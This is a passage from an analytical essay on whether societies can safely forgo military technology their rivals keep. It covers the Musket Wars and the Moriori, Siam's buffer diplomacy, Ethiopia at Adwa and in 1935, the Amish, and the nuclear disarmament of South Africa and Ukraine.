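Māori tribes fought the Musket Wars mostly between 1818 and 1840, and the wars may have killed as many as 20,000 people directly or indirectly, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. Ngāpuhi, the northern tribe beaten at Moremonui, lived around the Bay of Islands, where European ships called most often. Their leader Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and came home through Sydney, where he acquired at least 300 muskets. From 1821 he led large expeditions against tribes to the south that had few guns or none. In 1822 his men took Mātakitaki, a fortified settlement in the Waikato region, where many defenders died in the crush to escape.

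The southern tribes rushed to buy guns from Europeans, who took pigs, potatoes and flax fibre in exchange, so the tribes had to produce far more of all three. Women and slaves scraped the flax by hand, and some communities moved to unhealthy swampland to be near the flax. A tribe that preferred to use its labour for something else risked being attacked next. This was the pressure that Dafoe describes, and it took effect within years.

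The Waikato tribes recovered quickly, and by the end of 1831 they had enough muskets to invade Taranaki and take the fortress of Pukerangiora. Such attacks added to a migration south from Taranaki that had begun in the 1820s and included Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. These two tribes, which later conquered the Moriori, had therefore lost their own homeland in the same wars. In Schmookler's parable, one tribe flees from an aggressor to a remote place, but the Chatham Islands were already inhabited, so the refugees became the aggressors there.

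Large raids became less common in the later 1830s. By then most tribes had muskets and had learned to build trenches and earthworks against them, so raiders could no longer expect an easy victory. The spread of Christianity, the return of captives and weariness of war probably also contributed to the decline. Some tribes still fought each other with muskets after 1840.

Historians disagree about how far the musket caused the wars. In the older account, summarised in NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, Māori had little control over the effects of European contact, acquired as many guns as they could and then attacked their rivals. Angela Ballara challenged this in *Taua* (2003). She argued that tribes fought for reasons rooted in custom, often to settle old scores, and would have done so without guns, which only made the fighting more destructive. A review of *Taua* in *New Zealand Books* welcomed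 her approach and criticised R. D. Crosby's earlier history for relying on early European writers who saw Māori as savages driven by revenge.

Ballara and another historian, James Belich, also think the potato contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket did, according to NZHistory, a government history website. Potatoes produced a food surplus that could feed war parties on long expeditions. This weakens the case that the musket drove the bloodshed, but not the case that technology in general did, since the potato was also a European import.

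Ballara is persuasive about why tribes went to war, because they had fought over insults, land and killings long before Europeans arrived. Her argument is less relevant to who lost, because a tribe with 300 muskets could settle an old grievance on a scale that had been impossible before. The rush to buy guns is good evidence that Māori thought the weapons mattered, even if D'Arcy is right that early muskets were unreliable and an experienced enemy could overcome them.

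### Contact and warning time

The Moriori and the Māori both met Europeans in the late eighteenth century, but the Māori learned much more from the contact. European traders visited the mainland regularly, and a tribe could find out about muskets from allies, captives and refugees before a war party arrived. Even a beaten tribe could often retreat inland or join relatives elsewhere, buy guns and return. The Waikato tribes went from defeat at Mātakitaki to victory in Taranaki in about nine years.

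By 1835 the Moriori had known about guns for 44 years, but they had almost no warning of the invasion. The sealers and whalers had damaged their livelihood without trying to take the islands, so the Moriori had no experience that pointed to a conquest. Information went mostly to the Māori, whose sailors told people at home about the islands. Once the invaders had revealed their intentions, the Moriori had a few months at most, no supplier of guns and nowhere to retreat. Even the slowest rate of decline in the earlier catch-up example would not have helped them, because they first noticed their rival after it had landed.

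Copying rivals did not guarantee safety either. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had muskets and still left Taranaki. Once the mainland tribes had roughly matched one another, they faced a much stronger power in Britain, which annexed New Zealand in 1840. In the 1860s the colonial government went to war in Taranaki and confiscated much of the land there.

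## Siam, Ethiopia and the Amish: survival with less technology

Siam and Ethiopia both faced European empires with much better weapons in the nineteenth century, but they were still independent in 1900, when nearly all their neighbours had become colonies. Both had started behind and tried to catch up, and neither had renounced a technology. Siam, now Thailand, ceded land and legal powers to two empires that each wanted to keep the other out, while Ethiopia bought enough modern rifles to destroy an Italian army. The Amish, a Christian people of North America, deliberately go without cars and mains electricity, and can do so safely because well-armed governments defend them.

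### Siam opens its trade

Between 1821 and 1850 the British sent three envoys to ask Siam for freer trade. The court refused to give up its trading monopolies, which brought the royal treasury a large income. Mongkut, who became king in 1851, was more willing to negotiate. He read English and followed the Singapore newspapers, so he knew that Britain had beaten China in 1842 and gone to war with Burma again in 1852. He soon cut the import tax, allowed rice exports and let court agents import opium, all of which his predecessor had refused the British envoy in 1850.

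In April 1855 Mongkut's court signed a treaty with Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, after six days of negotiation. Siam abolished the monopolies, capped import duties at 3% and allowed British subjects in Siam to answer to their own consul instead of Siamese courts. Within about a decade it had signed similar treaties with eleven other Western countries.

Thai nationalist historians have long taught that British gunboats forced Siam to sign. *The Bowring Treaty of 1855 and the transformation of Siamese/Thai foreign policies* (Junsook, 2023) uses British and Thai records to argue that Britain made no threats, and that the court wanted the revenue from trade and hoped to avoid a war. The two views are closer than they look, because a king who signs after watching his neighbours lose wars is responding to force even if nobody threatens him. Dafoe describes this kind of anticipation.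 Signing early did get Siam better terms, since it paid no indemnity and lost no land, while China had lost both money and Hong Kong.

Junsook also thinks the treaty helped Siam stay independent until the end of the Second World War. It may have removed Britain's main reason to attack, but it gave Siam no protection from France.

### The crisis of 1893

Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, reformed the government. According to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019), he began setting up ministries on foreign models in 1892, sent students abroad and hired foreign experts. By then France ruled Vietnam and Cambodia and wanted the land east of the Mekong River, which is now most of Laos. French colonialists hoped the river would become a trade route into southern China.

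In November 1892 Siam's legation in London asked for a limited British protectorate, and in December it offered Britain a veto over any cession of territory in return for defence against annexation. Using British and French archives, Jeshurun (1970) shows in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* that the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, rejected both proposals and told France he would not interfere in its dispute with Siam. His officials advised the Siamese to give up part of the east bank "and save the rest".

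In July 1893 French gunboats sailed up the Chao Phraya River to Bangkok. France gave Siam 24 hours to accept its terms and then blockaded the coast. When the Siamese minister in London asked about naval support, Foreign Secretary Rosebery telegraphed Bangkok to make clear that Britain would not help defend the city.

Britain threatened war only at the end of the month, when Rosebery believed that France was about to seize Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces near Bangkok. He gave the prime minister two reasons for caring about Siam. He did not want another great military power on the eastern frontier of British India, which then included Burma. He also feared that France would put a tariff wall around Siam, whose trade British merchants practically monopolised. Siam kept the two provinces for the time being but lost the east bank of the Mekong.

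### Becoming a buffer

The Siamese still had some leverage, because Britain feared they might turn to France. In July 1894 the British government heard rumours that Prince Svasti, a Siamese diplomat, was negotiating a French protectorate. The new foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, was alarmed and reconsidered Britain's whole policy. He saw three options: abandon Siam, guarantee its independence jointly with France, or establish a British protectorate. He preferred the joint guarantee, partly because a protectorate would require a large military force. In March 1895 he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy a disputed town on the upper Mekong, so that he could offer to withdraw them if France agreed to the guarantee.

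Kimberley lost office before he could bargain, and his successor, Lord Salisbury, settled for less. On 15 January 1896 Britain and France signed a declaration covering only central Siam, mainly the basin of the Chao Phraya. Each power promised not to send troops there without the other's consent, not to seek exclusive privileges there, and not to make an agreement that let a third power do either. The American ambassador in Paris sent the text home with the dispatch *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*.

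The declaration allowed the two powers to act together to uphold Siam's independence but didn't oblige them to. It also left the rest of the kingdom without a guarantee. Salisbury publicly assured the Siamese that he recognised their rights there too. The Siamese tested this assurance by advertising in English newspapers for commissioners to work in eastern Siam, near the French possessions. The Foreign Office warned them that it would not allow British subjects to take the jobs.

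Siam gave up most of the outlying territory over the next thirteen years.

| Year | What Siam ceded | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | land east of the Mekong, to France | an end to the blockade |
| 1904 | two areas west of the Mekong, to France | French withdrawal from the port of Chantaburi, limits on who could register as a French subject |
| 1907 | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon, to France | small changes to the coastal border, jurisdiction over many of France's Asian subjects |
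| 1909 | its rights over Kedah, Kelantan, Terengganu and Perlis, to Britain | jurisdiction over British subjects, at first partly through special courts, and a loan of £4 million |

The loan appears in *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations 1900-1909*. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs denies that these were fair exchanges, and points out that France should already have left Chantaburi under the 1893 treaty. But the 1930s nationalist maps of Thailand's lost territories exaggerate how firmly Bangkok had held these lands. The Malay states, for example, had their own sultans and owed Siam tribute. For many people there, a European overlord replaced a Siamese one.

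Siam recovered its legal powers slowly. It could not set tariffs above 3% on most imports until it renegotiated its treaties between 1919 and 1926, and even then Britain secured a ten-year limit of 5% on cotton goods, iron, steel and machinery. *Siam in British Foreign Policy 1855-1938* reports that the last British legal privileges ended after 82 years. Siam lost land and freedom to set policy but kept self-government in the centre of the kingdom.

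### Diplomacy, reform or luck

Sardesai, in *Thailand Remains Independent*, attributes Siam's independence to its location, diplomacy and modernisation. Location probably mattered most. Burma's kings had also reformed their government, bought steamers and sent envoys to Europe. But Burma bordered British India, and its dealings with France in 1885 helped persuade Britain to annex what remained of the kingdom. Siam lay between British and French possessions, so neither empire could take all of it without risking a war with the other.

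Jeshurun argues that Britain and France decided Siam's fate without consulting its government. That is true of the declaration, but his evidence suggests that Siamese diplomats had some influence. Kimberley decided to press for a settlement partly because the Siamese kept hinting that they might turn to France. They made good use of a rivalry between the two empires that they could not have created.

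Reform helped make Siam stable enough to be a useful buffer. In 1892 British officials were prepared to leave disputed land in Siamese hands because they considered Siam fairly stable. Reform did not give Siam an army that could stop France, and British ministers told Prince Svasti that trying to build one would waste money. Works in Progress' *Why Thailand was never colonized* adds that Mongkut's discovery of an old stone inscription gave Siam proof of a long literary tradition, at a time when Europeans often justified conquest by calling other peoples primitive. This may have improved Siam's reputation, but Rosebery protected Siam because of frontiers and trade.

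### Ethiopia buys an army

Ethiopia had already lost badly to Europeans once. In 1868 a British expedition of 13,000 men marched inland to free hostages held by the emperor Tewodros II. It killed about 700 of his soldiers at Magdala and lost two men. Tewodros shot himself. The British did not want to stay and went home, which gave Ethiopia time to rearm.

Menelik II, who ruled the southern kingdom of Shewa before he became emperor in 1889, bought guns from any European who would sell them. Italy supplied thousands of rifles while it considered him an ally, and French traders brought more through ports on the coast. The poet Arthur Rimbaud, one of these traders, led a caravan carrying about 2,000 old rifles in 1887. Russia sent weapons too, because it wanted influence in a fellow Christian country. Menelik paid largely with ivory, gold and other goods from the lands he was conquering to the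 south.

The peoples of those lands suffered much of the harm done in keeping Ethiopia independent. In 1883 the Arsi Oromo, who lived south of Shewa, beat one of Menelik's armies despite its French and British arms, but he conquered them within a few years. Like the Māori refugees who invaded the Chatham Islands, he used imported weapons against people who had fewer of them.

Italy fell out with Menelik over a treaty they had signed in 1889. The Italian version required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate, but the Amharic version only allowed it to. Menelik renounced the treaty, and Italian forces began to advance from their colony of Eritrea on the Red Sea.

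Rifles alone did not stop the Italians. In January 1895, about 3,900 troops under Italian command, most of them Eritreans, defeated a northern Ethiopian army of some 19,000 at Coatit, although about 12,000 of the Ethiopians had rifles. But by the end of the year, Menelik had united most of Ethiopia's regional rulers behind him. In December, 30,000 of his soldiers overwhelmed an Italian outpost of 2,350 at Amba Alagi.

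### Adwa, 1 March 1896

The main armies faced each other for weeks near the northern town of Adwa, and both were running out of food. The Italian government wanted a victory, so General Oreste Baratieri advanced overnight with 14,500 to 17,800 men. Menelik had 73,000 to 100,000 men, most of them with rifles, as well as modern artillery. The Italian brigades lost touch with each other in the mountains, partly because of a poor map, and the Ethiopians defeated them one by one.

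Baratieri lost more than half of his army, with about 6,000 soldiers killed and nearly 3,900 captured. The Ethiopians had a similar number of deaths, between 3,900 and 7,000. They won because their larger army could withstand losses that the Italians could not. If the Ethiopians had been armed as they were at Magdala, even an army this large might have failed.

Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year but kept Eritrea, so Ethiopia remained cut off from that part of the coast. The Italian government had fallen after the defeat, and its successor chose not to pay for a larger war. Italy could have raised a much bigger army, as it did forty years later.

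### The Italian conquest and the restoration

Ethiopia continued to buy most of its weapons abroad. When Mussolini's Italy invaded in October 1935, the Ethiopians still fought mainly with rifles, many of them old. They had about a dozen aircraft, hardly any fit for combat, against several hundred Italian ones. From December, Italian planes dropped mustard gas on soldiers and villages, although Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned chemical warfare. The gas burned skin and lungs, and most of its victims had no masks or protective clothing. Italian troops occupied the capital, Addis Ababa, in May 1936, and the emperor, Haile Selassie, fled abroad.

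A state can buy rifles and teach peasants to use them in weeks, but an air force needs pilots, mechanics, fuel, airfields and a steady supply of spare parts, and Ethiopia had few of these. Menelik's purchases had closed most of the gap in infantry weapons but had not created the industry or schools Ethiopia needed to keep up in aircraft. Meiji Japan, by contrast, had copied the rifles it bought and then made its own.

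Technology explains only part of the difference between the two wars. Italy sent roughly 17,000 men to fight at Adwa but several hundred thousand to the war of 1935–1936. Italy might have won with an army that size even without gas, though probably more slowly. Mussolini also accepted losses that had brought down an Italian government in 1896.

Foreign support for Ethiopia had also changed. In the 1890s the European powers competed to arm Menelik. In 1935 Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and for months they refused to sell arms to either side, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own. Ethiopia had joined the League of Nations in 1923, and some fifty member states had promised it collective protection. The League imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil, and Britain let Italian troopships keep using the Suez Canal. None of the member states would fight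 for Haile Selassie.

That changed after Italy went to war with Britain in June 1940. British-led forces and Ethiopian fighters, some of whom had resisted since 1936, defeated the Italians in East Africa. Haile Selassie returned to Addis Ababa on 5 May 1941, exactly five years after the city fell. Ethiopia regained its self-government after a short time because Italy had attacked a stronger power. British officials then ran parts of eastern Ethiopia for years.

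### How the Amish choose

The Amish come closest to a society that knowingly gives up useful technology while its neighbours keep using it. They descend from Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only people old enough to choose, and they believe in living apart from the wider world. They refuse to use violence, even in self-defence.

Each Amish church district has its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules about dress, tools and behaviour, and no central authority decides for them all. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 3,285 districts in North America, each usually of 20 to 40 households. Members nominate men from the congregation as ministers and choose among them by lot. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to review the rules and affirm that they agree with them. If they are seriously divided, they may postpone communion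 until they settle the dispute.

A few members of an Amish district often start using a new device before there is any rule about it. The others watch how it affects the community, and the district then accepts, restricts or forbids it. Members mainly consider whether it would draw people away from home, make neighbours need one another less, or tie the community too closely to outsiders. Many districts forbid members to own a car but let them hire a driver, because car owners would soon live and work too far apart. Many keep the telephone out of the house but allow several families to share one in a shed.

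Penn State Extension's *Working with Plain Sect Growers*, a guide to working with Amish and conservative Mennonite farmers, stresses that groups vary in the technology they accept. A district can also change its rules. When dairies began to require refrigerated milk, Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, accepted cooling tanks that ran on diesel engines, but they still refused to have milk collected on Sundays. Economic competition had limited their choice, as Dafoe would expect, but the diesel engines let them keep their farms off the electricity grid.

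The Amish population has grown while living this way. Elizabethtown College estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, up 32% from 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years. At the average growth rate since 2017, doubling would take about 22 years, and at the past year's rate of about 2.5%, it would take 28. A single year's estimate is uncertain, though, because it relies partly on almanacs and local correspondents.

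The growing Amish population still depends on the society around it. The Amish buy manufactured goods, sell to outsiders and go to modern hospitals. As farmland has become expensive, many have taken up trades or moved away to start new settlements, including 43 in the past year.

### Protection by a state

The Amish also depend on a government that protects them and leaves them alone. The best-known test of this was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. A Wisconsin court had fined three fathers five dollars each for taking their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until 16. Two of the fathers were Amish and one was a conservative Mennonite. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–1 in their favour, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* recounts. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that high school threatened the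 Amish way of life and held that the state's interest in education, though strong, was not absolute.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented because the Court had weighed only the interests of the parents and the state, and he thought the children had rights of their own. The population figures don't show how the children's interests can suffer. A child who leaves school at 14 will find it harder to enter a profession outside the community, and this may be one reason why so many stay.

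EBSCO's *Amish Culture* also lists exemptions from military service and Social Security, the federal pension system. Both are limited. During twentieth-century drafts, the government generally required conscientious objectors to do civilian work instead. The 1965 Social Security exemption covers self-employed members and some employees of other members. The Amish still pay income and property taxes, so they help fund the armed forces and police that protect them.

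People with similar beliefs fared much worse without such protection. European governments executed thousands of Anabaptists in the sixteenth century. They continued to expel or imprison others long afterwards, which is why many Amish moved to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. In southern Ukraine, the Russian empire had excused pacifist Mennonites from bearing arms. When the state collapsed after 1917, armed bands killed hundreds of Mennonites, and some of the others gave up pacifism and formed militias. The Moriori had also faced armed attackers in 1835, with no government willing to intervene.

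### Whether a state could do the same

A state that copied the Amish would have to find a protector. The United States protects the Amish almost automatically, because they live on territory it already defends, where its laws against theft and murder apply to everyone. Protecting another country requires a new decision to risk war. Britain refused to take that risk for Siam in 1893, except where its own interests were at stake, and the members of the League of Nations refused to take it for Ethiopia.

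A foreign protector usually wants something in return. In 1894 Lord Kimberley, the British foreign secretary, demanded that Siam accept British advice on its foreign policy and warned that refusal could end Siam's existence as a nation. A modern alliance can be far more equal, and many states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them. But the ally has to keep up with its rivals on behalf of both countries.

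The small size of the Amish population also matters. They make up roughly one in a thousand people in the United States and Canada, so their refusal to fight hardly weakens either country. A large state that gave up its weapons would remove much of the military power that could protect states like it, and few allies could make up the loss.

A government could still assess technology the way the Amish do, by trying it on a small scale, watching how it affects people's lives, and revisiting the decision regularly. But it would also have to consider what a hostile neighbour could do with a technology it turned down, a question an Amish district can leave to the US government.

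## States that gave up nuclear or biological weapons

Since 1945 many governments have had to decide whether they could safely do without nuclear weapons while other states kept them. Most that considered building the bomb stopped before they had one. According to a survey in Verfassungsblog, states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so more than twenty of these efforts probably left no arsenal. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty states might have the bomb by 1975.

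The count overstates how often states gave up weapons they could have had, because it includes governments that did little more than discuss acquiring them. Only South Africa built nuclear weapons itself and then dismantled them all. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory.

### Protectors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had a nuclear-armed protector. South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and dropped it after the United States threatened to cut its support. Taiwan gave way to similar pressure. Both governments still relied on the American arsenal, so their survival is weak evidence on whether a state can do without nuclear weapons altogether. Argentina and Brazil had no such protector, but each was the other's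 main worry, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the five promise to help the others with civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

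The Non-Proliferation Treaty amounts to coordinated restraint with verification for a state whose main rival has also joined without nuclear weapons, but to unilateral restraint for a state that mainly fears one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty has also failed at times. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme before 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It is also unclear how much restraint the treaty caused, since states that did not want the bomb had the least reason not to sign.

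### South Africa

South Africa's white minority government decided in 1974 to develop a small nuclear arsenal. F.W. de Klerk, the president who later dismantled it, told parliament that the government had feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa (De Klerk, 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). Cuban troops began to build up in Angola in 1975, and South Africa was so isolated that it could not expect outside help if attacked. The government planned seven devices and completed six.

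According to De Klerk, South Africa never intended to use its nuclear bombs. The arsenal was partly a way to get a major power's protection. If the situation in the region became desperate, South Africa would secretly tell the United States or another major power about the bombs, hoping that power would step in to prevent a nuclear war.

By the time De Klerk took office in 1989, the threat had largely gone. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola had signed an agreement under which Namibia would become independent and 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola. The Cold War was ending too. De Klerk concluded that the bombs were no longer needed and stood in the way of better foreign relations. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* dates his order to destroy them to 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but De Klerk did not reveal that it had built the bombs until March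 1993. IAEA inspectors confirmed later that year that South Africa had dismantled the programme.

De Klerk had reason to present the decision as statesmanlike. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after the speech, describes the disclosure as a bid to end foreign and domestic scrutiny. Many people also suspected that white leaders did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. De Klerk began to repeal apartheid in the same period, as the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* pointed out. That timing fits both this suspicion and his own explanation equally well.

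South Africa became safer after it disarmed because Cuban troops left Angola and the Soviet Union collapsed, not because it had given up its nuclear weapons. No neighbour had nuclear weapons or an army that could match South Africa's, so its conventional forces were an adequate substitute. Disarming also brought an end to American nuclear sanctions, and South Africa resumed its seat at the IAEA's General Conference after twelve years. The white government lost power in 1994, when the country's own citizens voted it out.

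South Africa abandoned a weapon its government no longer needed, so the case resembles disuse and does little to show that a threatened state can safely disarm. The country could also have restarted more easily than a newcomer could have started, because it kept its nuclear material, its civilian industry and its scientists, although De Klerk said an independent auditor had checked the destruction of all hardware and design information.

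### The weapons left in Ukraine

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons while Russia, the state it feared most, kept thousands. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its soil, the third-largest arsenal in the world, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a journal forum on *Inheriting the Bomb*, Mariana Budjeryn's history of Ukraine's disarmament. About 1,900 were strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. The rest were tactical weapons, which the military moved to Russia by May 1992.

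Ukraine's parliament had declared its wish to be free of nuclear weapons in July 1990, before independence. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear and against Moscow. Budjeryn's *Looking Back* documents that political leaders also wanted the weapons gone because Moscow commanded the nuclear forces directly, and Ukraine could hardly become independent while Moscow controlled part of the military on its territory.

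A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 made Ukrainians more cautious. According to *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993), the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to threaten an invasion if Ukraine's leaders did not obey. Ukraine then began to build its own army and attach conditions to disarmament. In March 1992, President Leonid Kravchuk briefly halted the transfer of tactical weapons to Russia.

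People often say that Ukraine "had" a nuclear arsenal, but several kinds of control were involved, and different people held them.

| Kind of control over the strategic weapons | Who had it in 1992–1994 |
|---|---|
| authorising a launch | the Russian president |
| blocking a launch | the Ukrainian president, if the missile commander in Ukraine obeyed him |
| guarding and storing the warheads | Ukrainian military personnel |
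| making replacement warheads | Russia |

Kravchuk and the missile commander, General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. Budjeryn calls this a procedural veto because it relied on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. She wrote in her book that Moscow still ran the central warhead stores. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disputed this, and in the 2025 forum she accepted that Ukraine had taken over the stores in 1992. The correction makes it more plausible that Ukraine could have seized the weapons, but Budjeryn doubts that it would have changed Ukraine's decision.

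### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine claimed to own the nuclear weapons on its territory as an equal heir of the Soviet Union. Russia and the United States insisted that the Soviet Union could have only one nuclear successor. Budjeryn found that Ukraine mainly wanted Russia to treat it as an equal, though many in the West thought it was haggling or planning to become a nuclear power. Ukraine also wanted compensation and firm guarantees of its borders.

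In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on terms. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and, in return for their uranium, receive fuel for its power stations. The United States would pay to destroy missiles, silos and bombers. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left in June 1996.

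The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to put economic pressure on it. They had already made most of these promises in the United Nations Charter and other agreements. The only new promise was to consult if anyone questioned whether a party was keeping its word. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, stressed in 2014 that the memorandum was a political document, not a treaty, and had no means of enforcement.

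The wording of the Budapest Memorandum was ambiguous. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal explained in 2026 that the English text offers "assurances", which in American usage carry no duty to fight, while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees". Ukraine's leaders knew the promise was weak. President Leonid Kuchma, Kravchuk's successor, said after the signing, "If tomorrow Russia goes into the Crimea no one will even raise an eyebrow."

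Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014, and Russia annexed it and backed a war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Ukraine requested consultations under the Budapest Memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers attended the meeting in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not, although he was in the city. In February 2022 Russia launched a full invasion and tried to take Kyiv. Ukraine drove the Russian army back from the capital and still governs itself, but Russia occupies roughly a fifth of the country.

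### The case for a Ukrainian deterrent

Before Ukraine disarmed, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that it should keep its nuclear weapons. He thought Russia and Ukraine would probably come into conflict because they shared a long, open border and a terrible history, and disagreed about Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. He judged from population and economic output that Russia was about three times as powerful, so Ukraine's conventional army would eventually lose. He also expected that no Western country would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee. He saw nuclear weapons as the remaining option, and argued that they would deter Russia because a state facing conquest might well use them.

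Other scholars objected at the time. Steven Miller's reply, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, appeared in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Miller conceded at the start that the arguments for Ukrainian weapons were not trivial or easy to dismiss. Mearsheimer himself set out four objections and tried to answer them.

Critics argued that a nuclear Ukraine would encourage other states to build the bomb and would damage the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mearsheimer replied that insecurity drives states to want nuclear weapons, and that a Russian conquest of Ukraine would frighten Germany and Poland far more than Ukrainian missiles would. Critics also doubted that a new and unstable state could look after an arsenal or protect it from a surprise attack. Mearsheimer calculated that if such an attack destroyed every bomber and 90% of Ukraine's 176 missiles, the surviving 18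 would still carry 128 warheads. Even if only 13 of those reached Russian cities, the damage would be enormous.

Another objection was that Russia might attack before the arsenal was ready. Mearsheimer thought Russia would not dare, because it could never be sure of destroying every weapon. The final objection was that deterrence might fail, leading to nuclear war. He accepted this risk and called nuclear deterrence a "Faustian bargain", but he considered a conventional war between great powers the greater danger.

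He was right that Russia would become a threat and that the West would not promise to fight for Ukraine. But he also wrote that Ukraine was unlikely to surrender its weapons whatever other states did, and within a year it had agreed to. He expected a conventional Ukrainian army to lose, but it has held out since February 2022 with Western weapons and money. In the earlier illustration of timing, a rival could impose its will once it was three times as powerful. Western help, though it stops short of fighting, has evidently raised that threshold for Russia.

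### Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons

Mearsheimer's calculation about surviving warheads assumes that Ukraine could have launched them. He acknowledged that Ukraine supposedly could not, but reported that it was developing its own command system. Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that Ukraine could technically have established control "with some effort". But she doubted that the missiles would have been much use against Russia, because Soviet planners had built them to reach the United States and few important Russian targets were that far away.

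Ukraine would have found it harder to maintain the weapons than to seize them. Warheads have a limited life, and Ukraine had no plants to produce the material for new ones. Budjeryn, in the forum by Pifer and colleagues, says Ukraine knew how to build such plants but lacked the money. Its economy was shrinking badly, and the effort never got beyond a feasibility study. An article in War on the Rocks puts more weight on motive, concluding that Ukraine lacked political will rather than expertise. It cites a 1993 estimate by Ukrainian scientists that the country could have begun enriching uranium within five to seven years.

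Ukraine probably could have become a lasting nuclear power, but doing so would have taken some years and done the country great harm, much of it diplomatic. The United States had recognised Ukraine only after the former Soviet republics agreed to keep the weapons under a single command. According to Pifer, Ukraine would have lost its partnership with the United States, large amounts of Western aid and cheap international loans if it had tried to keep them. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* quotes Budjeryn, who considers the NPT "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to defy under such pressure.

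Few Ukrainian politicians wanted a permanent deterrent. Sinovets and Budjeryn, in *Interpreting the Bomb*, caution against assuming that Ukraine's leaders valued the weapons for the reasons American deterrence theory gives. Budjeryn found little sign of widespread fear in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war. Pifer concedes that the outcome could have been very different if Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion.

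### Whether they would have deterred Russia

A secure Ukrainian arsenal would probably have made Putin far less willing to march on Kyiv in 2022, but it might not have saved Crimea. Nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the British Falkland Islands in 1982, or Ukraine from occupying part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea in a few weeks with very little fighting. A Ukrainian threat to start a nuclear war over Crimea might not have been credible, because the war would have destroyed Ukraine as well.

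The more difficult problem is how Ukraine could have acquired a secure arsenal. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ukraine faced a 50% chance of a major Russian attack if it disarmed, and that a finished deterrent would have cut this to 10%. Suppose also that there was a chance *p* of a Russian attack while Ukraine was still taking control of the weapons. Keeping them then gives a total risk of *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which is below 50% only if *p* is less than about 44%. Mearsheimer's argument for keeping the weapons therefore depends on whether Russia would have hesitated to attack a half-finished arsenal. These figures also leave out the severity of a war, which could have been far deadlier between two nuclear states than the present one.

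Mearsheimer admitted that American hostility to a nuclear Ukraine would make a Russian attack more likely, because Moscow might expect the West to tolerate one. He wanted Washington to quietly help Ukraine become a nuclear power. Washington instead opposed this, so Ukraine would have had to go through the dangerous years of transition without the support his plan relied on.

Budjeryn argues that the war in Ukraine would have gone very differently, or perhaps not started, if Russia had had no nuclear weapons. Fear of escalation helped keep American troops out. In one respect, this strengthens the argument that renunciation invites displacement, because a rival that keeps the decisive weapon can use it to deter other countries from defending a state that renounced it.

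Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan gave up Soviet nuclear weapons. It has a very long border with Russia and belongs to no Western alliance, but Russia has not invaded it. Its government stayed on much better terms with Moscow, which may have limited its policy choices. Giving up the weapons left both countries more exposed to Russia, but Russia had a much stronger motive to attack Ukraine.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

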